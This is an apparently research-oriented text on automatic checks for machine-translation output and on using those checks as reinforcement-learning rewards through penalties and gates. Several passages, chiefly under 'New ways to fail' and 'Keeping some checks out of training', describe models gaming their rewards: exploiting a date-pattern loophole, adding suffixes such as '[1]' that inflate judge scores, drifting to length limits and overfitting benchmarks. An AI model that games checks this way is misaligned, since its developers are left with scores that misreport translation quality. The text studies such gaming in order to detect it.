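A verifiable constraint is a requirement on the output, such as "at most 40 words", that a program can check without judging quality. XML-Match already checked a constraint of this kind in 2020, but the idea spread through tests of how well language models follow instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. Each contains one or more of 25 types of instruction, such as writing 450 to 500 words, answering only in a given language or producing valid JSON. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 77% of the prompts.

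Even such simple tests can give wrong results. If a prompt asks for a fixed closing sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks prevent an exact match. Zhou, Lu and colleagues therefore added a looser test, which also checks the response without those marks, without its first line and without its last line, and accepts it if any version passes. This raised GPT-4's result to 79%. But the looser test can also accept a response that exceeds a word limit, because removing a line can bring it under the limit.

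Models can also learn the familiar constraints without learning to follow new ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that most models strongly overfit a small set of constraints, and introduced 58 new ones in the IFBench benchmark. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 96% on IFEval but 71% on IFBench.

Versions of these checks for translation followed in 2025 and 2026. *TOWER+* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) listed 28 categories of change that a user might request during translation, such as a different date format, and used regular expressions (text search patterns) to check for them. Its results also show that a model can translate well but follow instructions poorly. Tower-v2, an earlier model, nearly matched GPT-4o on XCOMET across seven languages (86.40 compared with 86.69) but scored 51% on IFEval, while GPT-4o scored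 85%.

*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 7,344 translation tasks in seven languages. Programs check data structure, placeholders, separators, code and glossary terms, while a language model rates style and the use of context. The results show that a modest difference in translation score can hide a large difference in how well models follow constraints. On tasks with one constraint, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters scored 10 points higher on xCOMET than the version with 0.8 billion, but 32 points higher on following the constraint.

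The glossary test also needed a correction because it looks for the exact term, so it fails correct translations that use another grammatical form, such as a plural. Sun and colleagues have a language model re-examine every output that fails. This reduces false alarms, but the test is then no longer a simple program.

Another approach takes the constraints from a human translation. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), a language model reads this reference translation and proposes constraints that the translation satisfies, such as the number of sentences. Such constraints reflect the translator's incidental choices, so if the translator wrote one long sentence, an equally good translation in two sentences fails the check.

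### Length, repetition and truncation

IFMTBench does not test length, so developers have to write their own test. A length band can come from human translations of the same language pair:

1. Collect several thousand source segments with human translations, from the same kind of text.
2. Remove tags and placeholders, then divide the number of characters in each translation by the number in its source, not counting spaces.
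3. Group the segments by source length, because the ratio varies more for short segments.
4. For each group, record the range that contains the middle 99% of ratios.
5. Flag any output whose ratio is outside that range.

Counting characters is better than counting words because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. The human translations must resemble the text being tested, since length ratios vary even within one language pair, as they did between Nakov and colleagues' Arabic–English test sets. Unlike the overall length ratio, this test applies to each segment separately, so a long output can't offset a short one.

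The band catches half-finished translations and long additions, but misses a missing "not" or a short invented clause. Because of how it is set, it also flags about 1% of the human translations used to define it. Many of these are legitimate expansions, such as "EU" translated into German as "Europäische Union", which has eight times as many letters.

A repetition test measures the share of four-word sequences in an output that repeat earlier ones. If a model gives a translation of 20 different words twice, 17 of the output's 37 sequences are repeats, or 46%. The program flags outputs in which this share is, for example, at least 20 percentage points higher than in the source. Comparing with the source avoids flagging translations of repetitive songs and legal texts. The test still flags a correct translation if the wording varies in the source where the target language has only one natural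 expression. It misses content repeated in other words.

A repetition test on single segments also misses a model that gives the same output for many different sources, as the BLEURT-trained model did with its hotel review. The program catches this by counting how many different source segments received the same output. Short interface texts need an exception, because "Abort" and "Cancel" can have the same correct translation.

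Truncation is easier to detect. A model normally ends a translation with an end marker, but the software stops it if it reaches a maximum number of tokens (words or word fragments). The program flags every output that reached the limit without an end marker. Almost all of these flags are right, although a translation can occasionally be complete at exactly that point. Translations into a language that needs more tokens per sentence will reach the limit more often, so a high rate of flags may mean that the limit is too low, not that the model is faulty. The test misses translations in which the model writes the end marker halfway through, but the length band should catch these.

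### Tags and placeholders

A markup test can compare the output directly with the source, so unlike XML-Match it doesn't need a reference. It has three parts:

1. Parse the output with the parser that the finished product will use, and flag any error.
2. Count each kind of tag and each placeholder in the source and in the output, and flag any difference. Link addresses and other attributes that must not change count as part of the tag.
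3. Compare the two trees, and flag the output if an element has a different parent.

Counting the tags detects output that has lost both tags of a pair, which a parser would still accept. Comparing the tag trees of the source and the translation detects a list item that has moved to another list, which leaves the counts unchanged. Placeholders must match the source character for character, so translating `{anzahl}` as `{number}` fails the check.

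A practical program checks the order of paragraphs and table cells, which normally have to stay in order, but not the order of tags within a sentence. For example, `The <b>red</b> <i>car</i>` correctly becomes `la <i>voiture</i> <b>rouge</b>` in French, because the adjective follows the noun. A program that requires the same tag order would flag this translation. Song and colleagues define structural identity by matching tags and parents, without mentioning order, so their definition accepts it. They also used structural identity to screen synthetic training documents, and had GPT-4o regenerate any pair whose trees differed.

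Grammar can also change the number of tags. In German, `<b>Turn off</b> the printer` becomes `<b>Schalten</b> Sie den Drucker <b>aus</b>` because the two parts of the verb are separated. Similarly, if a translation reverses the order of two `%s` placeholders, a careful translator writes `%2$s` and `%1$s` so that the program still inserts the right values. An exact comparison flags both correct translations as errors, and a developer has to allow for such cases one at a time.

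Like XML-Match, this test can't tell whether a tag encloses the right words. Finding such errors requires word alignment or a human reader.

Pass rates also depend on the other instructions in the prompt. In tests by Sun and colleagues, scores for preserving structure fell from above 94% to between 55% and 72% when the prompts included other constraints, such as a glossary or a style. A developer who monitors markup should therefore test with the same prompts that users will use.

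### Language

A language test can combine three programs, each of which works on the text that remains after removing tags, placeholders and links.

The script test computes the share of letters that belong to the requested language's writing system. It needs no training and works even on a single word, so it reliably detects Korean output when the user asked for Chinese. For Japanese, it must accept three scripts. It can't distinguish Danish from Norwegian, and it wrongly flags a Russian sentence made up mostly of product names in Latin letters.

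A program can use a language identifier, such as GlotLID, to predict the most likely language of the output, then flag the output if that isn't the requested language. This catches an English paraphrase of an English source, which an exact comparison with the source would miss. Language identifiers are weakest on short text, closely related languages and sentences that mix languages.

The copied-source test finds the longest run of consecutive words that the output shares with the source, and flags it if it has at least three words. This detects untranslated passages in sentences that pass the language identifier. The test also wrongly flags names such as "New York Times", along with addresses and quotations that should stay in the original language, and it misses single untranslated words.

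### How accurate are language identifiers?

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested the language identifier GlotLID using F1, which reaches 100 only if an identifier finds every text in a language and never gives that language's label to a text in another. Averaged over the languages it supports, GlotLID scored 96.5 on FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences, but 68.6 on volunteer-labelled lines from web pages.

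Part of this gap may come from the labels. The program that compared language codes could fail to match equivalent ones, such as a general code for Arabic and a code for one variety. The volunteers also disagreed on 2.3% of the lines that several of them had labelled, mostly about varieties of Arabic. Results are much better for widely spoken languages. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 99.9 for GlotLID on FLORES sentences in languages that Google's older identifier CLD3 also covers.

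These figures don't show how GlotLID performs on short segments, because Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed lines of fewer than ten characters and the remaining lines averaged 215. There seems to be no published breakdown of GlotLID's errors by length, but Meister and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They trained their own identifier, UniLID, and fastText, the type of classifier that GlotLID uses, on the same Wikipedia texts. UniLID was 2.3 percentage points more accurate than fastText on texts of 101 to 150 characters and 0.3 points more accurate on texts of at least 1,000. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so fastText must have been wrong on at least 2.3% of the shorter texts. GlotLID was trained on different data, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

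Other evidence suggests that language identifiers need roughly a sentence of text. Van der Goot (2025) concluded in *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification* that inputs of up to 100 characters are enough for robust identification, and trained an identifier for 2,034 languages that was right 94.4% of the time. In her slides, Burchell, one of the CommonLID researchers, recommends "extreme suspicion" of results on fewer than five to seven tokens. Very short texts may have no single correct label. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) notes that the text alone often doesn't determine one.

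Language identification is less dependable on short segments, which is a problem for interface texts and web pages. The segments in CzechDocs average 4.5 words, so many are too short to identify reliably. A developer can join neighbouring segments before identifying their language, but may then miss a single segment in the wrong language. For the shortest segments, the script and copied-source tests are safer.

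GlotLID identified languages slightly more accurately than GPT-5, a general-purpose language model, and it needs far less computation. On a sample of texts in 76 languages, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured an F1 of 93.5 for GlotLID and 91.8 for GPT-5.

Limiting a language identifier to a few plausible languages might reduce its errors on short text. Meister and colleagues note that UniLID allows this without retraining because it scores each language separately. But the list should include close relatives of the requested language. If Norwegian is requested and Danish is missing from the list, Danish output may pass as Norwegian. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a pipeline for collecting web text, cites broad coverage as a reason for choosing GlotLID, since an identifier can mistake a language it doesn't support for a related one that it does.

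Published false positive rates are easy to misread as false alarm rates. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report an average false positive rate of 0.1% for GlotLID over 76 languages. For Norwegian, the rate would be the share of texts in all other languages that GlotLID labels as Norwegian. A developer monitoring Norwegian output would miss a wrong-language output each time GlotLID made this mistake. A false alarm occurs when GlotLID gives correct Norwegian output another label, and the false alarm rate is one minus the recall for Norwegian. The 0.1% average is also a poor guide to how often GlotLID labels Danish as Norwegian, because most of the other languages look nothing like Norwegian.

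### Numbers and links

A program can easily find wrong digits, which neither COMET nor a mixture of scores handles well. It extracts all numbers from the source and the output, converts them to one format (the German "1.234,5" is the English "1,234.5"), and compares the two lists, ignoring order. It also checks that web and email addresses match exactly.

Comparing the numbers in the source and translation detects 1980 in place of 1970, but not two numbers that have changed places, as when "from 3 to 5" becomes "from 5 to 3". It also misses wrong numbers that the source or translation spells out in words. Correct translations fail the check when they express a quantity differently. English "2 million" is 200万 in Chinese, which counts in units of ten thousand, and "3 pm" is "15 Uhr" in German. Following an instruction in *TOWER+* to write dates as MM/DD/YYYY turns "January 10th, 2024" into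 "01/10/2024", which contains a number that the source doesn't. Checking that links are unchanged can also reject a correct translation, since the website may have a version in the target language.

These false alarms depend strongly on the language pair, so a developer should look at the numbers that professional translators change before deciding which differences to allow.

### Four outputs compared

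Suppose the German source is

`Öffnen Sie das Menü <b>Extras</b> und wählen Sie %s aus, bevor Sie die 3 Computer neu starten oder dieses Fenster schließen`

and the English reference is

`Open the <b>Tools</b> menu and select %s before you restart the 3 computers or close this window`

A model produces four outputs:

- Sound: `Go to the <b>Tools</b> menu and choose %s before restarting the 3 computers or closing this window`
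- Overlong: the reference followed by "so that none of your recent changes will be lost when the program starts again"
- Tag lost: the reference without `</b>`
- Partly German: the reference with "oder dieses Fenster schließen" in place of "or close this window"

Each tag and the placeholder count as one word for BLEU and TER. The length band is an assumption for this example.

| Measure or test | Sound | Overlong | Tag lost | Partly German |
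|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.436 | 0.538 | 0.852 | 0.770 |
| TER | 0.316 | 0.789 | 0.053 | 0.211 |
| Length ratio, allowed 0.6–1.2 | 0.78 | 1.44, fail | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Repeated word sequences | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Ended before the token limit | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Markup parses | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same tag counts and tree | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Same placeholders | pass | pass | pass | pass |
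| Latin script | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Identifier returns English | pass | pass | pass | probably pass |
| No copied source | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Same numbers and links | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Only the sound translation passes every test, yet BLEU ranks it last and TER ranks it third. The partly German output would probably pass a language identifier, since 11 of its 15 ordinary words are English, but it contains four consecutive words from the source.

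The length test accepts a wide range of ratios. If the overlong output had stopped after "lost", it would still have ten invented words, but it would pass with a ratio of 1.17. A narrower range would catch this addition but also flag more correct translations.

### Why averages hide a rising failure rate

If training doubles the rate of wrong-language output from 1% to 2%, a corpus BLEU of 40 falls by only about 0.4 points, as in the earlier example of ten wrong-language segments in a thousand. A developer could easily overlook that drop.

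Comparing failure rates is more sensitive because every segment counts as one pass or one failure. The number of segments needed for each model is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after training. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 segments per model.

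Detecting a rise in a failure's rate from 1% to 5% takes about 280 segments, while detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500. Many test sets have only one or two thousand segments, which is too few for the rarest failures. But most of these tests don't need reference translations, so a developer can run them on any amount of source text.

The formula assumes that the two models translate different segments. If both translate the same ones, the developer can ignore the segments that both get right or both get wrong, and count only the rest. If the trained model repeats all the old failures and adds new ones, about 800 segments are enough to detect the rise from 1% to 2%. The developer again needs about 2,300 if the two models fail on entirely different segments.

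Running many tests creates another kind of false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one by luck. Lowering the level for each test to 0.5% keeps the overall risk near 5%, but raises the number of segments needed from 2,300 to about 3,900.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When a failure is rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.5% of outputs are in the wrong language, and that an identifier detects 95% of these but also flags 1% of correct outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, the results would be:

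| | Outputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 50 | 47.5 |
| Right language | 9,950 | 99.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 147 |

Only 47.5 of the 147 flags (32%) are right. Counting the flags gives a wrong-language rate of 1.47%, almost three times the true rate. If the true rate were 5%, 83% of the same identifier's flags would be right. Burchell therefore warns in the slides that precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on how common each language is in the test.

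If the developer knows the test's error rates, a simple correction recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0147 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 0.5%. Developers rarely know the error rates so precisely, but they can get an estimate by running the same tests on the human reference translations, where nearly every flag will be a false alarm or an unusual but acceptable translation. If the tests flag 1.0% of the references and 1.5% of the model's outputs, roughly 0.5% of the outputs probably have a real problem.

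The trained model must also be compared with the starting model to show whether training caused the problem. If the true rate in this example doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the flag rate rises from 1.47% to 1.94%. False alarms make the change harder to detect. Detecting it requires about 11,900 segments per model with this identifier, compared with about 4,700 with a perfect test.

Both comparisons assume that the test's error rates stay the same, but training can change them. If a model learns to write shorter sentences or keep more English technical terms, the identifier may make more mistakes even when the output is in the right language. A developer who sees the flag rate rise should have someone who knows the language read a sample of flagged outputs from both models. Reading a sample of outputs that passed also gives a rough idea of what the tests miss.

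## What happens when the checks become part of the reward?

Adding a check to the reward usually makes the failure it detects less common. But a badly chosen check can leave the model with little to learn from, or train it to avoid correct translations. Once a check is part of the reward, a good result on it is also weaker evidence that the translations are good.

### Penalties and gates

A developer can combine a metric with a check in two main ways. An additive penalty subtracts a fixed amount w for each violation:

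reward = metric − w × violations

A gate multiplies the metric by the result of the check, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

reward = metric × check

A penalty deters a violation only if w is larger than what the violation adds to the rest of the reward. In the English–Japanese example from Ichihara and colleagues, the simplified English sentence received a reward of 1.56 and the Japanese translation 1.09, so any penalty below 0.47 would have left the English sentence ahead.

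With a gate, the developer doesn't have to choose w, because failing output loses its whole score. But the gate has to cover the whole reward. If it applied only to the BLEURT part of that example, the English sentence would still get 0.99 for readability, only 0.10 less than the Japanese one. Multiplying by zero works only if the metric is never negative. Zero is the best possible MetricX score, so WALAR gives wrong-language output −25 instead.

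Some evidence suggests that making one reward conditional on another works better than increasing a reward's weight. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly. When one reward was much easier to earn, the models often concentrated on it regardless of the weights. Giving the easier reward only when the harder one reached a threshold improved the priority objective more than increasing that objective's weight did. Gates in translation usually make the harder reward (quality) depend on the easier one (the check) instead, so this result supports them only indirectly.

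### One broken tag in a group of four

Suppose GRPO samples four translations, and the one with the highest metric score, C, has a broken tag. The table shows each translation's advantage under four rewards.

| Translation | Metric | No check | Penalty of 0.02 | Penalty of 0.10 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.48 | −0.39 | +0.48 | +0.58 |
| B | 0.42 | +0.29 | +0.65 | +1.26 | +0.69 |
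| C, broken tag | 0.45 | +1.45 | +1.17 | −1.45 | −1.73 |
| D | 0.38 | −1.26 | −1.43 | −0.29 | +0.46 |

Without a check, GRPO reinforces the broken translation, C, more than any other. A penalty of 0.02 is too small to change that, because C scores 0.03 higher than B. A penalty of 0.10 puts C last and keeps the scores of the other three well apart.

The gate lowers C further, but it also narrows the spread of the intact translations' advantages from 1.55 to 0.23, so training reinforces D, the weakest of them, almost as strongly as B. This happens because the large drop in C's score inflates the standard deviation. A very large penalty has the same effect. With w = 1, the three intact translations would get advantages between +0.53 and +0.63.

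A check in the reward only matters in groups that contain both passes and failures. If 20% of outputs fail independently, 83% of groups of eight contain at least one failure. At a failure rate of 1%, only 8% of groups do. A gated model therefore learns mainly to pass the check at first, and quality influences its training more as failures become rare.

Normalising the metric and the check separately before adding them, as GDPO and MO-GRPO do, keeps more of the differences in quality. In this group it gives A +0.09, B +0.87, C −0.28 and D −0.68 (GDPO then rescales over the whole batch, which doesn't change the order). But C, the broken translation, now ranks above D, which is intact. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI agents for caregivers, raises the same objection to GDPO, that an attempt that scores 8 on its goal but violates a safety rule can beat a safe attempt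 that scores 5. Giving the check 1.2 times the metric's weight would put C last here, but another group might need a higher weight.

### Gated rewards in use

The developers of RIVAL use gates in a more recent set of translation models for 150 languages. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Index-Translate*, describe separate specialist models for general translation and for translation with instructions. The general specialist's reward is

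reward = language gate × XCOMET × adequacy

The gate is 0 if the output is in the wrong language. XCOMET compares the output with a reference, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judges adequacy, lowering the score for omissions, additions and similar errors. Because the terms are multiplied, a fluent translation with an XCOMET score of 0.9 and an adequacy score of 0.5 gets a reward of only 0.45.

The instruction specialist has a second gate:

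reward = language gate × hard-check gate × (quality + soft constraints)

The hard checks cover required structure, terminology, and whether code and placeholders are preserved. Style and use of context are soft constraints, because a language model has to judge them by degree.

Liu, Wang and colleagues use a similar rule in *R3S* to train models to solve mathematics problems in the language of the question. A response passes only if it has the required format, stays in that language and doesn't repeat itself. A response fails the repetition check if it contains the same 20-token sequence twice, or the same line of at least 20 tokens six times. A correct answer that passes earns 1, a wrong answer that passes earns 0.1, and any response that fails a check earns 0.

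In Tower+, by contrast, the model could earn a reward during GRPO just by passing a check, meaning that its translation matched a text pattern. To build the training examples, Rei and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B generate source texts, each with one to four instructions from the 28 categories that text patterns can check. They kept an example only if the source didn't already satisfy the instructions and some translation both matched the patterns and scored at least 0.8 on CometKiwi.

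### How much do the checks contribute?

The cleanest test in translation comes from Ichihara and colleagues, who trained the same English–Chinese model with and without a language penalty. Their readability score is lower for easier text, and the starting model averaged −2.44. The penalty set this score to 10 for any output that langdetect, a language identifier, didn't recognise as Chinese. BLEURT scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so no gain in BLEURT could offset that. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared each model's translations with those of the starting model.

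| Training | Non-Chinese output | BLEURT | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 0.69 | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 0.62 | 33.2% |
| GRPO with penalty | 1.2% | 0.70 | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.71 | 71.7% |
| MO-GRPO with penalty | 0.6% | 0.71 | 74.0% |

The first column of results is weak evidence by itself, because langdetect supplied both the penalty and the measurement. But the win rate also more than doubled, and a model would be unlikely to achieve that just by fooling langdetect. MO-GRPO without a penalty did about as well as GRPO with one, which means that much of the original problem came from how GRPO combined the two scores.

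*R3S* provides a less controlled comparison with the 0.1 language bonus that failed for Korean. With that bonus, the reward for a correct answer is 1 if the model reasons in English and 1.1 if it reasons in Korean, so reasoning in Korean increases the average reward only if it lowers accuracy by less than ten percentage points. The smallest model scored 39.7% on Korean questions when trained on correctness alone, reasoning in other languages, and 26.2% when trained with R3S, reasoning in Korean. This was the only one of the study's 15 combinations of model and language where the gap exceeded ten points, and the only one where the bonus failed.

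The match may be partly luck. R3S includes other kinds of training, so its accuracy is only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by reasoning in Korean. With the bonus, the same model was 17.9 points less accurate on Japanese questions than when rewarded for correctness alone, yet it still reasoned in Japanese. The calculation doesn't arise with the gated reward, because a correct answer in the wrong language earns nothing.

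*Index-Translate* reports results before and after reinforcement learning, but doesn't report a run without the gates. In the 9-billion-parameter general specialist, wrong-language output in low-resource languages fell from 3.4% to 1.2%. XCOMET and the adequacy judge may have contributed to the drop, since both can also penalise the wrong language. The improvement apparently didn't last. The released model averages this specialist's parameters with those of two others and then trains further, and it produces the wrong language 4.0% of the time on low-resource language pairs.

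Rei and colleagues compared their training stages and found that GRPO contributed least. It raised the IFEval score but didn't measurably improve translation. They then discovered that some prompts in the public part of their training data were badly formatted, while the reward still required exact compliance. After they removed these prompts, GRPO no longer improved the IFEval score, and they suspect the earlier gain came from overfitting to the benchmark. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the 28 translation categories.

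Giving a constraint more weight can also lower quality. Li, Yu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter dubbing model to produce translations with a requested number of syllables. Doubling the weight of the syllable reward raised the share of outputs within 10% of the target from 63% to 74%, but lowered the quality rating from 0.76 to 0.69 on a 0-to-1 scale.

### New ways to fail

The date pattern in Tower+ tests only the format of a date, so a response consisting of just "01/10/2024" would match it without translating anything. Rei and colleagues don't report such behaviour, but the reward does nothing to discourage it. FormatRL's validity reward had the same gap, since text without any tags is valid. A gate closes the gap if the metric gives such output a low score. BLEU would, but a metric with its own weaknesses might not.

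Small rewards for passing can also make a poor attempt worthwhile. Suppose a long attempt at a hard problem has a 5% chance of being correct, a 35% chance of being wrong but well formed, and a 60% chance of failing a check. Its expected R3S reward is 0.085, which is less than the 0.1 earned by a short wrong answer that is sure to pass.

Gates also don't prevent errors they don't test for. Some outputs in the *Index-Translate* training ended with an invented citation mark, "[1]", or with "/ End/". Li, Yu and colleagues treat these as failures of the language-model judge and cite research showing that added suffixes can raise such judges' scores. A new check could ban these two endings, but the model could start producing another. Li, Yu and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the translator's latest output, as in RIVAL.

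A model can drift to the edge of the range a length check allows, because the check treats all outputs inside that range alike. In the earlier German–English example, the range was 0.6 to 1.2 and the sound translation had a ratio of 0.78, so a model could make that translation 50% longer and still pass. EA-RLVR's limit of twice the reference length leaves even more room. If the metric favours added content, as reference-free MetricX did in the gymnastics example, training will push the output towards the upper limit. The failure rate would stay at zero, so a developer needs to watch the average ratio as well.

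A gradual penalty outside the range doesn't fully prevent this. For general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues gave a length reward of 1 to responses within 10% of the reference length and less to others. A response 20% too long still earned 0.92. They combined this reward with a quality score that tends to favour long responses. GRPO training of a Qwen model raised the quality score from 5.55 to 5.81, while the average length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.36.

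If every output in a group fails the gate, GRPO gets no learning signal from that group. With a failure rate of 90%, this happens in 43% of groups of eight, even if the failures are independent. Difficult sources make it more common because failures then cluster in the same groups. Multiplying several gates also makes it more common, since an output must pass all of them. Ten independent checks that each pass 90% of outputs will together pass only 35%.

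*R3S* deals with this by giving the model a hint. When all six responses in the target language are wrong, the program adds the first 200 or so tokens of a correct English solution to the prompt and samples again. This produced at least one correct response for about 70–80% of such problems. Adding the hints to an otherwise identical training run raised the share of correct answers in the right language from 44.1% to 46.5%. The equivalent in translation might be to include the reference among the candidates, as minimum risk training does, provided the reference passes the check. Another remedy is to give partial credit, as FormatRL's TreeSim reward does.

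*R3S* also measured how often a pass/fail reward rejects good translations. Liu, Wang and colleagues wanted translations of mathematics problems to preserve every detail needed for the solution. They didn't trust COMET to check this, because it had scored a Korean translation that wrongly said "quadrilateral" higher (0.872) than a correct one that said "parallelogram" (0.831). Instead, they had the model try to solve each translated problem six times in English, and rewarded the translation if at least one attempt succeeded.

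A zero could therefore mean that the translation was wrong or that the problem was too hard. Of the translations that another language model judged correct, 31.3% got no reward. Restricting the training to problems that the model could solve at least a third of the time in the original English reduced this to 5.2%. Translation also improved on FLORES-200, a set of general texts, where COMET rose from 82.1 to 84.7. Raising the threshold to half the time reduced the errors to 3.8% but left too few problems to train on, and accuracy fell.

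False alarms therefore matter more in a reward than in monitoring, where a person can look at a flagged output and dismiss the flag. In the earlier language identifier example, only 32% of the flags were right. If that identifier became a gate, about two-thirds of the outputs it scored zero would be correct translations. In the group of four, a rejected correct translation would get the same −1.73 as a broken one.

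A check does the most damage when its mistakes follow a pattern. A gate that requires identical tag counts will always reject `<b>Schalten</b> Sie den Drucker <b>aus</b>`, so the model will learn to leave part of the German verb out of the bold text. Likewise, if a gate rejects copied source words, the model would learn to translate "New York Times". Developers can handle such exceptions one by one when they use the checks only for monitoring, but they have to program them in before training on the checks.

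### Keeping some checks out of training

If a model fails a rewarded check less often, either its translations have improved or it has learned to satisfy the check without improving them. Only evidence from outside the reward can show which. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiment, the independent judge's assessment supported the explanation that the translations had improved. In Tower+, the IFEval gain disappeared after the data were cleaned, which suggests that the model had only learned to satisfy the check.

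*Index-Translate* falls somewhere in between. The instruction specialist's score for following instructions rose from 0.767 to 0.860 on the developers' own test, which uses hard checks similar to those in the reward. On IFMTBench, which other researchers built, it rose from 0.866 to 0.898. Reinforcement learning closed 40% of the distance to a perfect score on the developers' test and 24% on IFMTBench, so the gain carried over, but less strongly. For the general specialist, XCOMET on FLORES-200 rose by 0.005, while COMET-22, which wasn't in the reward, fell by 0.002. These changes are tiny, but their direction is consistent with metric interference.

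No published translation experiment seems to have used some checks as rewards, held out others, and compared both with human judgments. The case for holding checks out therefore rests on these partial comparisons and on the general problem of testing a model with its own training target.

Leaving a check out of the reward also has a downside, because the model may never stop making the mistake it detects. If a lost placeholder would break a program, it makes little sense to leave out the placeholder check just to preserve a test. A developer can include that check in the reward and keep a different test for the same kind of failure. To catch output in the wrong language, for example, the developer could use GlotLID in the reward and monitor the model with another language identifier and the copied-source test.

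Suppose both identifiers flag 1.5% of outputs before training. If the rewarded one then flags 0.2% and the held-out one 1.4%, the model has probably learned to avoid flags from the rewarded identifier without improving its choice of language. If both rates fall to 0.2%, the improvement is more likely to be real, though identifiers trained on similar texts may make the same mistakes.

A held-out check loses its independence if developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose that 20 versions all have a true failure rate of 1%, and a developer tests each on a different set of 1,000 segments. The best result will typically be about 0.5%, just by chance. Retesting the chosen version on new segments removes this bias. But if the developer has spent months adjusting the training to lower the same failure rate, the model may have adapted to the check's weaknesses, and new segments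 won't correct for that.
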